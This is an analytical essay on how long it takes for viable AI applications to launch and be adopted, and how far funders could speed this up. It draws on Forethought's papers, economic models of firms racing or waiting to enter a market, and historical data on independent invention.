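# How soon markets deliver valuable AI applications, and how far their arrival can be moved

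## The claim and the dates it depends on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. An AI application uses such a model for a particular task, such as helping programmers write software or monitoring hospital records for signs of an outbreak. Somebody usually has to choose the task, connect the model to the right data, test the results, design a way for people to work with it and persuade them to use it. After a model becomes good enough for a task, it can take months or years before most of the people who would benefit are using it.

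The length of that wait matters most to people who think some applications are more urgent than others. A philanthropist might fund better forecasting tools, hoping that governments will have them before the next crisis. The usual objection is that if such a tool is valuable, some firm will sell it soon after it becomes possible, so the philanthropist's money makes little difference.

### What the authors claimed in March 2025

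Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) granted part of this objection in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought about applications that could lower the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They wrote that market forces will "to some extent" ensure that valuable applications appear "not too long after they become viable". They found it "hard to imagine counterfactually moving a key application forward by decades", meaning decades earlier than it would have arrived anyway.

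The sentence about decades is a concession in a paper that argues for action, and the authors immediately qualify it by saying that the market "has gaps, and needs time to work". Money and talent are flowing into AI because there are more opportunities than people taking them, so at any moment some worthwhile applications have not been built. The authors thought it might be possible to speed up the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications by only a few weeks or months. They allowed "many months or even years" for applications that firms have less incentive to build, that are harder to envision, or that face some other obstacle.

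The inflow of money is decent evidence that unfilled opportunities exist, but it doesn't show which applications are waiting, or for how long. The authors give no measurements of the wait, so the weeks, months and years are their judgement. Vaintrob gave a similarly informal estimate when she discussed the paper with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, putting the gap between an underlying capability and a usable product at "months, at least". She thought much of the delay was unnecessary.

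Three propositions sit close together here, and they call for different evidence:

- Applications launch soon after AI models can support them.
- Nobody could bring an important application forward by decades.
- Shifts of weeks, months or a few years are possible, and they can matter.

If launches do follow quickly, it takes little further argument, set out below, to show that no one can bring them forward by a decade. But ruling out a decade doesn't show that launches are quick: if the typical wait were nine years, a funder could still gain up to nine years. Quick launches also make useful acceleration harder, because the faster the market moves, the fewer months anyone can gain on it. The authors argue that those months can still be valuable, because while AI improves rapidly, a small difference in time can mean a large difference in capability, and can decide whether a protective tool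 arrives before the danger it is meant for.

Fist, Burga and Hwang, however, warn in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the American think tank the Institute for Progress, that many benefits of AI may not come quickly, or at all, under existing commercial incentives. Their examples include AI that automates the replication of scientific studies and research into medical treatments that nobody can patent. If no firm, government or charity would ever launch an application, it would never arrive, and the argument against a delay of decades would no longer hold. The disagreement is therefore mostly about unprofitable applications, for which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect delays of years and Fist and colleagues see no guarantee of arrival.

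### Viability, launch and widespread use

The running example here is an application that Vaintrob and Moorhouse discussed, an AI system that grades pundits' statements and produces a track record for each pundit. Its *viability date* is the earliest date when the AI models then available could support a useful version with reasonable development work. Its *launch date* is when somebody first offers a usable version to the people who need it. Widespread use comes later, when people who follow the news routinely consult the tool. The *launch lag* runs from viability to launch, and the *adoption lag* from launch to widespread use.

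To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose models become good enough in month 0, a company launches the tool in month 24, and the tool reaches widespread use in month 60. The launch lag is then 24 months and the adoption lag is 36 months.

Because the definition includes the words "to those who need it", an application can launch for some users before others. The careers charity 80,000 Hours observes in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that advanced forecasting tools might get built by default for profitable uses such as financial trading, while other kinds of prediction attract much less commercial interest. If a trading firm keeps a forecasting system to itself, the system has launched for the firm's traders, but the launch lag continues for a health ministry, even if the same model could serve both.

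Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, uses the term "product overhang" for the cause of a launch lag, when a model can already do something but nobody has built the product that lets it do so. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls a feeling at Anthropic that there was a product overhang when he began work on the tool, and says he has the same feeling today. The wider term *capability overhang* covers the whole gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for, so it also includes products that are on sale but that few people have adopted.

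Even when firms offer a product promptly, decades can pass before most people have it. Cherny's example is the tractor. An Iowan inventor built one in the 1890s, but by Cherny's rough dating, tractors outnumbered horses on American farms only in the 1960s. Early tractors were expensive, farmers needed training, and a machine that worked for wheat might not work for corn. He thinks AI is going through the same process much faster. Still, a claim about when products launch is different from a claim about when people use them.

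Four more terms help to judge attempts to change these dates. The *default path* is what would have happened without the intervention. The *counterfactual shift* is the difference between an application's actual date and its date on the default path. If a charity launches the track-record tool in month 18, and a company would otherwise have launched it in month 24, the charity has moved the launch by six months, however long people use its version. The *arrival rate* is the chance per year that someone launches a given application that nobody has launched yet. At a steady 50 per cent, half of such applications would still be unlaunched after one year and a quarter after two. *Present value* is what a future sum is worth today, so at an interest rate of 5 per cent, $105 due in a year has a present value of $100.

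### The bound on acceleration

Write V for the viability date, L for the launch date on the default path and L′ for the launch date after an intervention. Suppose the intervention consists of building, so that a team takes models as it finds them and turns them into a product. Before V, by definition, no reasonable amount of such work yields a useful version. L′ therefore cannot fall earlier than V, and it follows that

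L − L′ ≤ L − V.

The left side is the counterfactual shift and the right side is the launch lag. Work that starts from existing models cannot bring a launch forward by more than the launch lag. A shift of twenty years would require an application that would otherwise have gone unbuilt for at least twenty years after models could support it.

In practice the gain is usually smaller. In the illustration, where the launch lag is 24 months, a team that starts in month 10 and needs six months to build will launch in month 16 and gain eight months. Preparation can recover some of the difference. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of his views, includes the advice to build for the model that will exist in six months. A team that guesses well could have its product ready on the viability date, but no earlier.

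The derivation holds V fixed, but research or data can move it. To test a forecasting system on past events, for example, developers need questions whose answers were not in the model's training data, and such questions are scarce. Vaintrob suggests collecting time-stamped records of obscure developments that other sources do not track, such as events in a small city. A good enough collection might let developers train a useful forecaster from a model that would otherwise have fallen short. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend work on datasets, methods of grading performance and the allocation of computing power. They set aside learning algorithms and most questions of model architecture as too general to favour one application over another. Fist and colleagues expect applications with plenty of training data, such as protein design, to improve quickly, and they infer that targeted work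 on such starting conditions could change the order in which capabilities arrive.

Building a product can be hard to distinguish from moving its viability date. Vaintrob cites work from around late 2023 by the research organisation Epoch AI on what developers can add to a finished model through extra training on selected examples, better prompts and *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools or take a task in steps. As she recalls, these additions could fairly easily match a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power spent on the model's initial training. If developers multiplied that computing power by five every year, for example, the additions would be worth between one and two years of waiting for better models. But most of this is ordinary development work, which the definition of viability already allows for. Only a technique or dataset beyond what a competent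 developer would normally attempt brings V forward.

The other exception concerns the adoption lag. The bound limits how far the launch date can move, but not how soon people adopt the product. Vaintrob worried about how to get anyone to look at the track-record tool, and she was drawn to improving platforms that people already use. The paper's remedies include better interfaces, a trusted brand, privacy technology for cautious users and early work to prepare the institutions that ought to adopt a tool. Suppose the charity launches in month 24, when the company would have, but persuades newspapers to print the track records beside pundits' columns, so that widespread use comes in month 40 instead of month 60, a gain of 20 months with no change in the launch date. With V fixed, the most anyone could bring widespread use forward is the launch lag plus the adoption lag, or 60 months here.

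The inequality does not limit delay, because L′ has a minimum but no maximum. In the illustration, a legal ban in month 23 could hold the tool back for ten years or permanently, although the launch lag on the default path was only two years. Any limit on delay would have to come from something else, mainly rival developers who step in when one drops out. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a similar argument that delaying is harder than accelerating, but also concedes that an acceleration may have no lasting effect.

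### Why viability is hard to date

An application's launch usually leaves a public record, but nothing records when it became viable. The launch proves that the application was viable by then, but not how long it had been viable. The definition's phrases "useful version" and "reasonable development work" are also vague enough that honest people could disagree by years about the date.

Estimates of how long COVID-19 vaccines took to arrive differ widely because they count from different events. 80,000 Hours uses the vaccines as an example of a long lag, since researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s and the vaccines arrived some fifteen years later, in late 2020. Fist and colleagues cite an mRNA vaccine as an example of great speed, with nine months of development at more than ten times the normal pace. The technique may have worked in the mid-2000s, but no one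 could develop a vaccine against COVID-19 until the virus appeared at the end of 2019. Whether a vaccine against some other disease was viable in, say, 2008 depends on how much further laboratory and clinical work one considers reasonable.

Claude Code raises the same difficulty on a scale of months. Cherny told Platformer that he built the first version in a couple of days, when Anthropic's model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fifth of the company's engineers started using the tool the day he released it internally, which suggests it was viable by late 2024, soon after he joined. Yet in the same interview he describes the model of that time as "not very good yet", and according to the unofficial summary, a weaker source, the product fit its market poorly for months until the more capable Opus 4 arrived in 2025. The earlier date is right if "useful" means useful to engineers inside an AI company,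 and the later one if it means useful to most paying customers. If we use the later date, Claude Code launched before it was viable, so there was no launch lag to shorten.

In hindsight, people tend to date viability too early. Once somebody has shown how to make a product work, the missing steps look small, and people remember the first impressive demonstration better than the many tasks at which the same model failed. An analyst who dates viability too early will overestimate both the lag before launch and how much it could be shortened. The opposite mistake is to infer the viability date from the launch itself. The lag is then always zero, and the claim that applications appear soon after they become viable is true by definition.

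A fairer method would fix the task, the users, the standard of usefulness and the development budget in advance, then try to build the application on models released at different times. The release date of the oldest model that met the standard would estimate V. That estimate would probably still be somewhat early, because a team working today knows techniques that nobody had when the old model was new.

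Moorhouse said, for example, that one could almost imagine building the track-record tool already, and Vaintrob agreed. In February 2026, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) still presented a similar tool, "reliability tracking", as an idea for others to build. It would show users the track record of a speaker's statements on a topic, with a warning on the bad ones. If Moorhouse and Vaintrob were right, the launch lag had by then lasted about a year, but it may not have started if the models of 2025 made too many errors for readers to trust their grades.

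## Why firms enter soon after an application becomes feasible

A viable application can stay unbuilt for years because building it would lose money. Firms normally wait at least until the *break-even date*, when an application's expected revenue first covers the cost of building it. Competition gives firms a strong reason to enter soon after that date, but does much less to make the date come sooner.

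### When building pays

Let W be what an application is worth to its maker at launch, which is the present value of its future revenue minus running costs. Let C be the cost of building it, and suppose C falls at a steady rate d per year as models improve. The application breaks even when C has fallen to W.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an application is worth $8 million to its maker but would cost $32 million to build on its viability date. It breaks even after two years if costs halve every year, or after about seven months if they fall tenfold every year. Rivals can't shorten this wait much, because they don't want to spend more than they will earn either. Because W includes only what the maker earns, an application that benefits society but earns its maker little may break even very late or never.

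Now suppose one firm has the exclusive right to build the application. If it launches on the break-even date, it spends $8 million to earn $8 million. If it waits a year and costs halve, it makes a profit of $4 million. The table extends this example using an interest rate of 10 per cent.

| Years after break-even | Cost of building ($m) | Profit at launch ($m) | Value of that profit on the break-even date ($m) |
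|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The owner does best by waiting about three years. At any moment, waiting a little longer saves dC per year in building costs and loses r(W − C) per year in interest on the postponed profit, where r is the owner's discount rate. The owner should launch when the two are equal, which happens when

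C = W / (1 + d/r).

A cost that falls at rate d takes (1/d) ln(1 + d/r) years to fall from W to that level. With continuous compounding, d is 0.69 if costs halve each year and 2.30 if they fall tenfold each year. At r = 10 per cent, the owner waits about 3.0 years beyond break-even in the first case and 1.4 years in the second. Investors who demand 30 per cent would wait 1.7 and 0.9 years.

However slowly costs fall, the formula never gives a wait longer than 1/r, which is ten years when r is 10 per cent. So even a firm with no competitors would not delay a profitable application for decades unless something outside the model held it back.

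Rivals remove most or all of this wait. Suppose a second firm could build the same application at the same cost, and whoever launches first gets all the revenue. If the first firm plans to launch in year three, the second can take the $7 million profit by launching a week earlier. The first firm would then prefer to launch a week before that. Each firm keeps gaining by moving its launch ahead of the other's until the planned launch reaches the break-even date, when there is no profit left. This can happen even if the second firm never builds anything, because the first only has to believe that it could.

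### Barzel and the models of racing firms

This reasoning goes back to the economist Yoram Barzel, who saw the race as a problem. Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* reports that Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, compared technological opportunities to fisheries and pools of oil. People use up such resources too fast when anyone may take what they reach first. In the illustration, the racing firms spend $8 million on something that would cost $1 million three years later. Barzel suggested granting or auctioning the exclusive right to develop each opportunity, which would restore the three-year wait.

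Kitch replied that patents already work as exclusive claims of this kind, because inventors can obtain them long before an invention is commercially useful. He also explained that races start when a technical advance makes something newly possible, because many people may then look for it, and those with similar resources will find it at about the same time. The release of a new AI model to thousands of developers on the same day fits that description well. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology.

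An early launch that wastes the builders' money can still be good for everyone else. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, observes that when firms race for a patent, it is granted earlier and so expires earlier, which passes some of the profit they lose to consumers.

Later models dropped the assumption that the first firm takes everything. Reinganum (1989), in *The timing of innovation*, reviewed how expected benefits, research costs and interactions between competitors determine spending on innovation over time. In her 1981 model, as Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, two firms choose when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper to adopt over time. Each firm commits in advance to an adoption date, one adopts before the other, and the first earns more. In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole removed the commitment. Each firm then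 tries to adopt just before the other, which pushes the first adoption earlier until adopting first earns no more than adopting second.

If the follower also makes a profit, firms stop undercutting each other's launch dates while the leader can still make one. The first launch then comes between the break-even date and the date a sole owner would choose. The worse it is to come second, the closer that launch is to the break-even date.

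The evidence that Hoppe reviews partly supports this mechanism. A study of American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967 found that in towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the offset printing press. This is consistent with fear of a rival speeding up adoption, but a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that firm size and expectations mattered, but found little evidence that firms responded to their place in the order of adoption. Both studies concern firms that buy equipment, so they only indirectly test whether firms race to launch products.

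Competition can also end before anyone finishes the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes a model in which a firm's chance of making a discovery depends on its accumulated experience. If a firm that is behind can never overtake the leader, it gives up even when the leader's head start is tiny. Firms keep competing if they learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because the one behind then has a chance to overtake. In AI, the head start might be a hospital group's exclusive access to patient records. Once potential rivals see that they can't catch up, the hospital group can take its time, as a sole owner would.

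### Why firms may wait for one another

Being first is often worth less than earlier research suggested. That research credited *pioneers*, the first firms to sell in a new product category, with an average market share of 29 per cent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that the main databases left out firms that had failed and let firms decide whether they counted as pioneers. In one database, 52 per cent of firms claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used published historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. The gap was much shorter in mainframe computers, where Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951 and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

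These findings bear more on who profits than on when products launch, since the pioneer sets the launch date even if it later fails. We also can't tell from the sample how many products no firm dared to pioneer. But a firm that expects imitators to take part of its revenue will put a lower value on W, and we can use the model to calculate the resulting delay. If the first entrant expects to keep only half of the $8 million, costs must halve once more before it breaks even. That takes another year if costs halve yearly, and under four months if they fall tenfold yearly. If it expects to keep only a tenth, the delay is 3.3 years or one year, respectively. So when costs fall quickly, imitation has to be severe to delay a launch for long.

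Learning from others is a separate reason to wait. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, model two firms that don't know whether a new market is good. Each firm investigates privately and may discover at any moment that the market is bad, if it is. The longer a firm goes without finding this, the more confident it becomes that the market is good. Each firm sees when the other enters, but not what the other earns.

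In the early months, a firm's entry is weak evidence about the market, because the firm has had little time to investigate. The other firm therefore holds back, which gives the entrant a temporary monopoly and makes going first attractive. Later, entry is strong evidence that the market is good. The other firm would follow at once, so neither wants to go first. Under some conditions, the model produces early entry, then a pause, then further entry once a firm is confident enough to enter without expecting a temporary monopoly. Compared with the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit, entry in the early phase comes too soon, and later entry tends to come too late.

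The pause is a problem for estimates of the wait for an application that assume a steady arrival rate. If no firm launches an application in the first rush, the chance of a launch may fall to almost zero for some time, even in a good market. Chen and colleagues find that customer loyalty to the first brand can help, because it raises the reward for going first.

Whether firms race or wait depends partly on how likely the product is to succeed. In one of Hoppe's models, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to everyone whether it is profitable. Firms race if the probability of success is above a certain threshold but wait for each other if it is just below, so a small loss of confidence can cause a large delay.

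Whether firms rush to enter also depends on development costs. In a model by Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, one firm enters early with a poor product, while the other keeps developing and eventually earns more with a better one. Later work that Hoppe describes found that coming second has this advantage only when each improvement requires heavy spending. When quality improves with time at little cost to the firms, they race to enter. Many AI applications are close to this low-cost case, because a product built on another company's model gets better whenever that company improves the model. An application that needs a clinical trial or a costly new dataset is closer to the case where waiting pays off.

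Firms may hold off because they expect better models, but this reason for waiting is probably weaker for software than for factories. Hoppe cites theoretical work in which the announcement of a new discovery delays adoption of the current technology, and a study of circuit-board manufacturers that found this effect in practice. Uncertainty about the future lengthens the wait further when a firm can't recover its money, the case analysed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). A circuit-board manufacturer that has bought the wrong machine is stuck with it, but the maker of an AI application can often switch to a new model and keep most of its other work.

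Racing can also lower quality. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that firms may patent too early for fear of a competitor, cutting short the research needed to develop the invention properly. The equivalent for AI applications would be a product that reaches the market on the break-even date but is barely usable, though a product that isn't usable at all doesn't count as a launch.

### How close the rivals are in AI

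The threat of entry is credible only if another firm can get a model that is nearly as good. One test is how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best *closed* models, which their makers keep on their own computers. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

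For each day in the period, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. This standard is generous because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was higher than the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but lower than that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out five months earlier.

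Even six months may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that leading companies don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the lag was about seven months. The gap doesn't seem to be closing either, since Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

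The gaps between the closed models are smaller. According to the scores that Epoch AI published with the estimate, OpenAI led in August 2025 with GPT-5, and the lead then passed to Google in November, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. Some of these changes mean little, since the December lead was about 0.7 points on scores with error margins several points wide. But for a firm that wants to build an application, a near-tie is as useful as a change of leader. At the end of May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, while the best open-weight model was about eight points behind OpenAI's.

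These lags are short compared with the waits in the break-even model. Suppose only one company has a model that can support some application, and it wants to wait 1.4 or 3.0 years past break-even for costs to fall. On any of these estimates, outsiders could build the application on a downloadable model within about a year, and another large AI company could probably build it sooner. Exclusive access to the best model therefore gives a company little room to delay.

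However, close competition between models doesn't guarantee competition in every application. Dozens of firms could have the model they need for the track-record tool for pundits, yet none might think it worth building. The race requires at least two firms that have noticed the opportunity and expect to profit from it. This is much more plausible for programming assistants than for software that monitors disease outbreaks.

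### How fast the cost falls

The last parameter to set in the model is d. The computation used to train a model of a given ability has clearly fallen, but the rate depends heavily on which models one compares. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 than GPT-4 had in March 2023, with less than a sixth of the training computation. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold per year, at which a sole owner with a 10 per cent discount rate would wait about 2.4 years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 implies a much faster fall, because it slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. However, Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and progress will always look fast when the comparison starts from a model that used unusually large amounts of computation for its ability.

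Training computation is also only indirectly related to what an application's maker pays. Most makers rent a model and pay per *token*, a short piece of text. A task may not get cheaper when the price per token falls, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.6 with no such reasoning and with limits of up to 120,000 tokens. The price per token was the same, but the bill for one question could differ enormously between these settings. So the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score can fall steeply while a firm that always uses the newest model at full effort pays the same or more. The break-even date depends on the price of the cheapest model that does the task well enough. An application that works only with the best model on the market benefits less from falling prices, at least until cheaper models catch up.

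A lower price for using a model brings break-even forward in two ways. It reduces C, because developers have to run many tests during development. It also raises W, because using the model is a running cost after launch.

But much of the cost of building an application has nothing to do with models. Someone must collect data, check results, obtain approvals and learn what users need, and the cost of this work may barely fall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an application requires $4 million of computing, which becomes ten times cheaper every year, and $4 million of other work, whose cost stays the same. The total falls from $8 million to $4.4 million after one year and $4.04 million after two. An application worth $5 million to its maker would break even within the first year, but one worth $3 million never would, because the other work alone costs $4 million.

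## What past inventions show about the gap between feasible and available

Under the break-even model, the wait can last from a few months to forever, depending on costs and revenues that outsiders rarely know. Past inventions can show which waits have been common. But nobody recorded when those inventions became viable, so most researchers have measured something close to the launch lag, such as how fast competitors copied a new product or how often two people independently made the same invention.

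### How soon competitors followed

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the first competitor took to enter the market after each of 46 major product innovations was introduced commercially in the United States. The average was almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years for innovations in 1967–86. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which shrank the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets.

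The time to imitation is measured from when a product goes on sale, so its tenfold fall doesn't show that the wait for new products fell tenfold. A product that had been feasible for fifty years before its launch counts the same as one that had been feasible for a month. The time to imitation also doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the launch lag. Imitators have the advantage of seeing that the product works and sells, but they may also face the pioneer's patents and loyal customers.

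The finding matters more for the threat of entry, which makes firms hurry in the racing models. A firm needn't worry much that rivals will launch a new product first if they take 33 years to copy one already on sale, but it should if they take three. However, the 46 products span a century, so there are only a few for each period, and the data end in 1986, before the web existed.

### How often people invent the same thing

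A second inventor close behind the first is better evidence of what would have happened without the first. If Alexander Graham Bell had never worked on the telephone, Elisha Gray, who went to the patent office on the same day as Bell in 1876, would presumably have launched one. If so, Bell's work made the telephone available only slightly sooner.

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 "multiples", cases in which more than one person independently made the same discovery or invention. Most were scientific discoveries. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) reports that another sociologist, Robert Merton, later found 261. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), Merton proposed that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. *Classics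 in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death but were made again by other scientists.

Merton thought that many people abandon their own work once they hear that someone else has finished. Kelly, in *What Technology Wants* (2010), gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote in 1949 that he had started on a set of questions, seen several authors pursuing the same line of work, and turned to something else. This surely happens, but it makes Merton's hypothesis hard to test, because whenever a discovery has only one known discoverer, we can always suppose that others gave up.

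Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that a list of examples proves only that independent discovery can happen. Measuring how often it happens also requires knowing how many discoveries had a single discoverer. The early lists also included discoveries made years apart. Ogburn and Thomas, for example, counted Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity and its rediscovery 35 years later, in 1900, as a multiple discovery.

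Clancy therefore looked for studies that covered a whole field. In structural biology, scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit almost every finished model in a shared database before publication. Hill and Stein found from these deposits that 2.9 per cent of proteins had two teams working on them independently. In a 1966 survey of scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

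The figure is far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, so the patent office had to settle disputes between applicants who claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides these by about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent. This count misses everyone who gave up before applying, and inventors have more reason to give up than scientists do. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention.

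Potter got a very different answer by looking only at important inventions. He took about 190 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, dating from 1800 to 1970, and searched the history of each for other inventors. In 105 cases (55 per cent), somebody else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases (38 per cent), somebody else had succeeded or come close. These shares varied little between kinds of invention, and the overall share of multiples changed little over time. Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time, which is more than Potter's count supports.

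Some of Potter's duplicates would not have worked as replacements. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs filed for its own patent in 1948, but the materials of Lilienfeld's day almost certainly ruled out a working one. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. Such cases suggest that people were often looking for an invention well before it was viable. If so, they would probably have noticed soon after it became viable. However, Potter had to judge whether two efforts were independent, and he acknowledges that he will have got some of these judgments wrong.

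Kelly also cites Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions as evidence of how far behind the runner-up was. In 45 per cent of the disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent the gap was under a year. But someone who was ten years late would have had little to dispute, so a sample of disputes was bound to contain mostly short gaps.

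### From a reinvention rate to a wait

Clancy also derives a rough rate of reinvention from patent applications that examiners rejected. Of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14 per cent later gave an examiner grounds to reject a newer application for lack of novelty. Not all of these applications were true reinventions, because applicants can often narrow their claims and try again. In another sample, examiners rejected 56 per cent of applications for lack of novelty at some point, and 32 per cent of applications never became patents. Even if lack of novelty caused all of those failures, only 57 per cent of the applications rejected for it failed. Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives 8 per cent per decade, but Clancy hesitates to put much weight on this number.

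Suppose we nevertheless treat it as a constant arrival rate for inventions that nobody has made yet. The mean wait is then

10 / −ln(1 − 0.08) ≈ 120 years,

and half of such inventions would still be missing after 83 years. The table applies the same formula to Clancy's other rates. The 10 per cent for important ideas is a supposition that he uses to show how much the answer changes, and he has no measurement behind it.

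| Basis for the rate | Chance per year | Mean wait (years) | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected patent applications | 0.8% | 120 | 85% |
| Scientific papers, low | 2% | 50 | 67% |
| Scientific papers, high | 3% | 33 | 54% |
| Important ideas (supposed) | 10% | 9.5 | 12% |

The rows for papers assume that a project takes one year. If it takes two, the mean waits double.

The patent data probably overstate how long valuable applications would take to arrive by default, so the 120-year figure is weak evidence against the claim that markets deliver them soon. The data record people who repeat an invention after it already exists. By then the product may be on sale, and nobody can get a second patent for it, so a person who would otherwise have made the same invention has good reason to stop. On the default path, where the first inventor never appears, that person carries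 on. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted them, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. That change only let people learn of inventions somewhat earlier, so the effect of never learning of them could be much larger.

Wartime secrecy nearly removed this deterrent. Kelly describes the physicist Spencer Weart's research on teams that raced to harness nuclear energy during the Second World War, mostly without access to each other's work. Six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently found the formula for the critical mass needed for a chain reaction, and a Japanese team came close. But all of them were pursuing an obviously important goal, so we can learn little from their success about inventions that few people want.

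Substitutes also shorten the wait, because users mostly care whether an invention does the job. Kelly cites a history of Edison's electric light that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs, who used different filaments, wires and strengths of current. A patent examiner might have treated many of these bulbs as separate inventions, but a person who wants to read at night needs only one that works. Similarly, if a charity abandons the track-record tool for pundits, a newspaper can end the wait by building a different one that readers trust as much.

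The average also hides how soon the most valuable inventions would reappear. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of every 100 patented inventions are obviously valuable and each has a 10 per cent chance of reinvention per year. About 65 per cent of them would reappear within a decade. If 5 per cent of the other 95 also reappeared in that time, the overall rate would still be 8 per cent per decade, even though the mean wait would be under 10 years for the valuable inventions and about 195 years for the rest. There is good evidence that people crowd towards more promising problems. In the structural biology database, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved drew 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the other papers.

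Other errors inflate the estimate, so even 8 per cent per decade may be too high for an ordinary patent. Many applications fail for reasons other than a lack of novelty, and some rejected applicants had copied an existing invention and hoped the examiner wouldn't notice.

Long waits remain plausible for ideas whose importance is hard to see in advance. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile there, because so few people work on each idea that if one gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else succeeds. The Cold War produced some examples by keeping American and Soviet mathematicians apart. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

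Potter suspects that this danger is small, because multiples were common even though his list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only later. He grants that the evidence is weak, because he didn't compare those inventions separately with the rest. His list also can't include anything that everybody missed. Kelly reports that across 1,546 cases the number of independent discoverers followed a *Poisson distribution*, the pattern typical of rare chance events, and he takes this as a sign that inventors are largely interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also leaves some possible discoveries with no discoverer. If possible discoveries had an average of one discoverer each, for example, 37 per cent would have none.

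### Inventions that seem to have come late

Some inventions look as if they could have appeared centuries earlier. Crawford (2022) argues that an invention won't happen if it is technically impossible or has no market, so we should be surprised only by delays that occur once it is possible and has a market. In the break-even model, an invention without a market may be viable but hasn't yet reached its break-even date.

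Potter's later *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026) tries to estimate the whole gap between possibility and invention. He asked Anthropic's model Claude when each of a list of major inventions would first have been plausible and when it would have been straightforward. Claude gave dates for 166 of them. By those dates, 90 per cent appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, but only 64 per cent appeared within 50 years of becoming plausible. For 30 inventions the average gap was more than a century, and all but one of these dated from before 1900.

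The gaps were much shorter in the twentieth century. All 60 inventions after 1900 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and three quarters appeared within 10. The other 15 or so took between 10 and 50 years, so a gap of more than a decade was not unusual even for a major invention. The gaps were longest for medical inventions and shortest for electronic ones.

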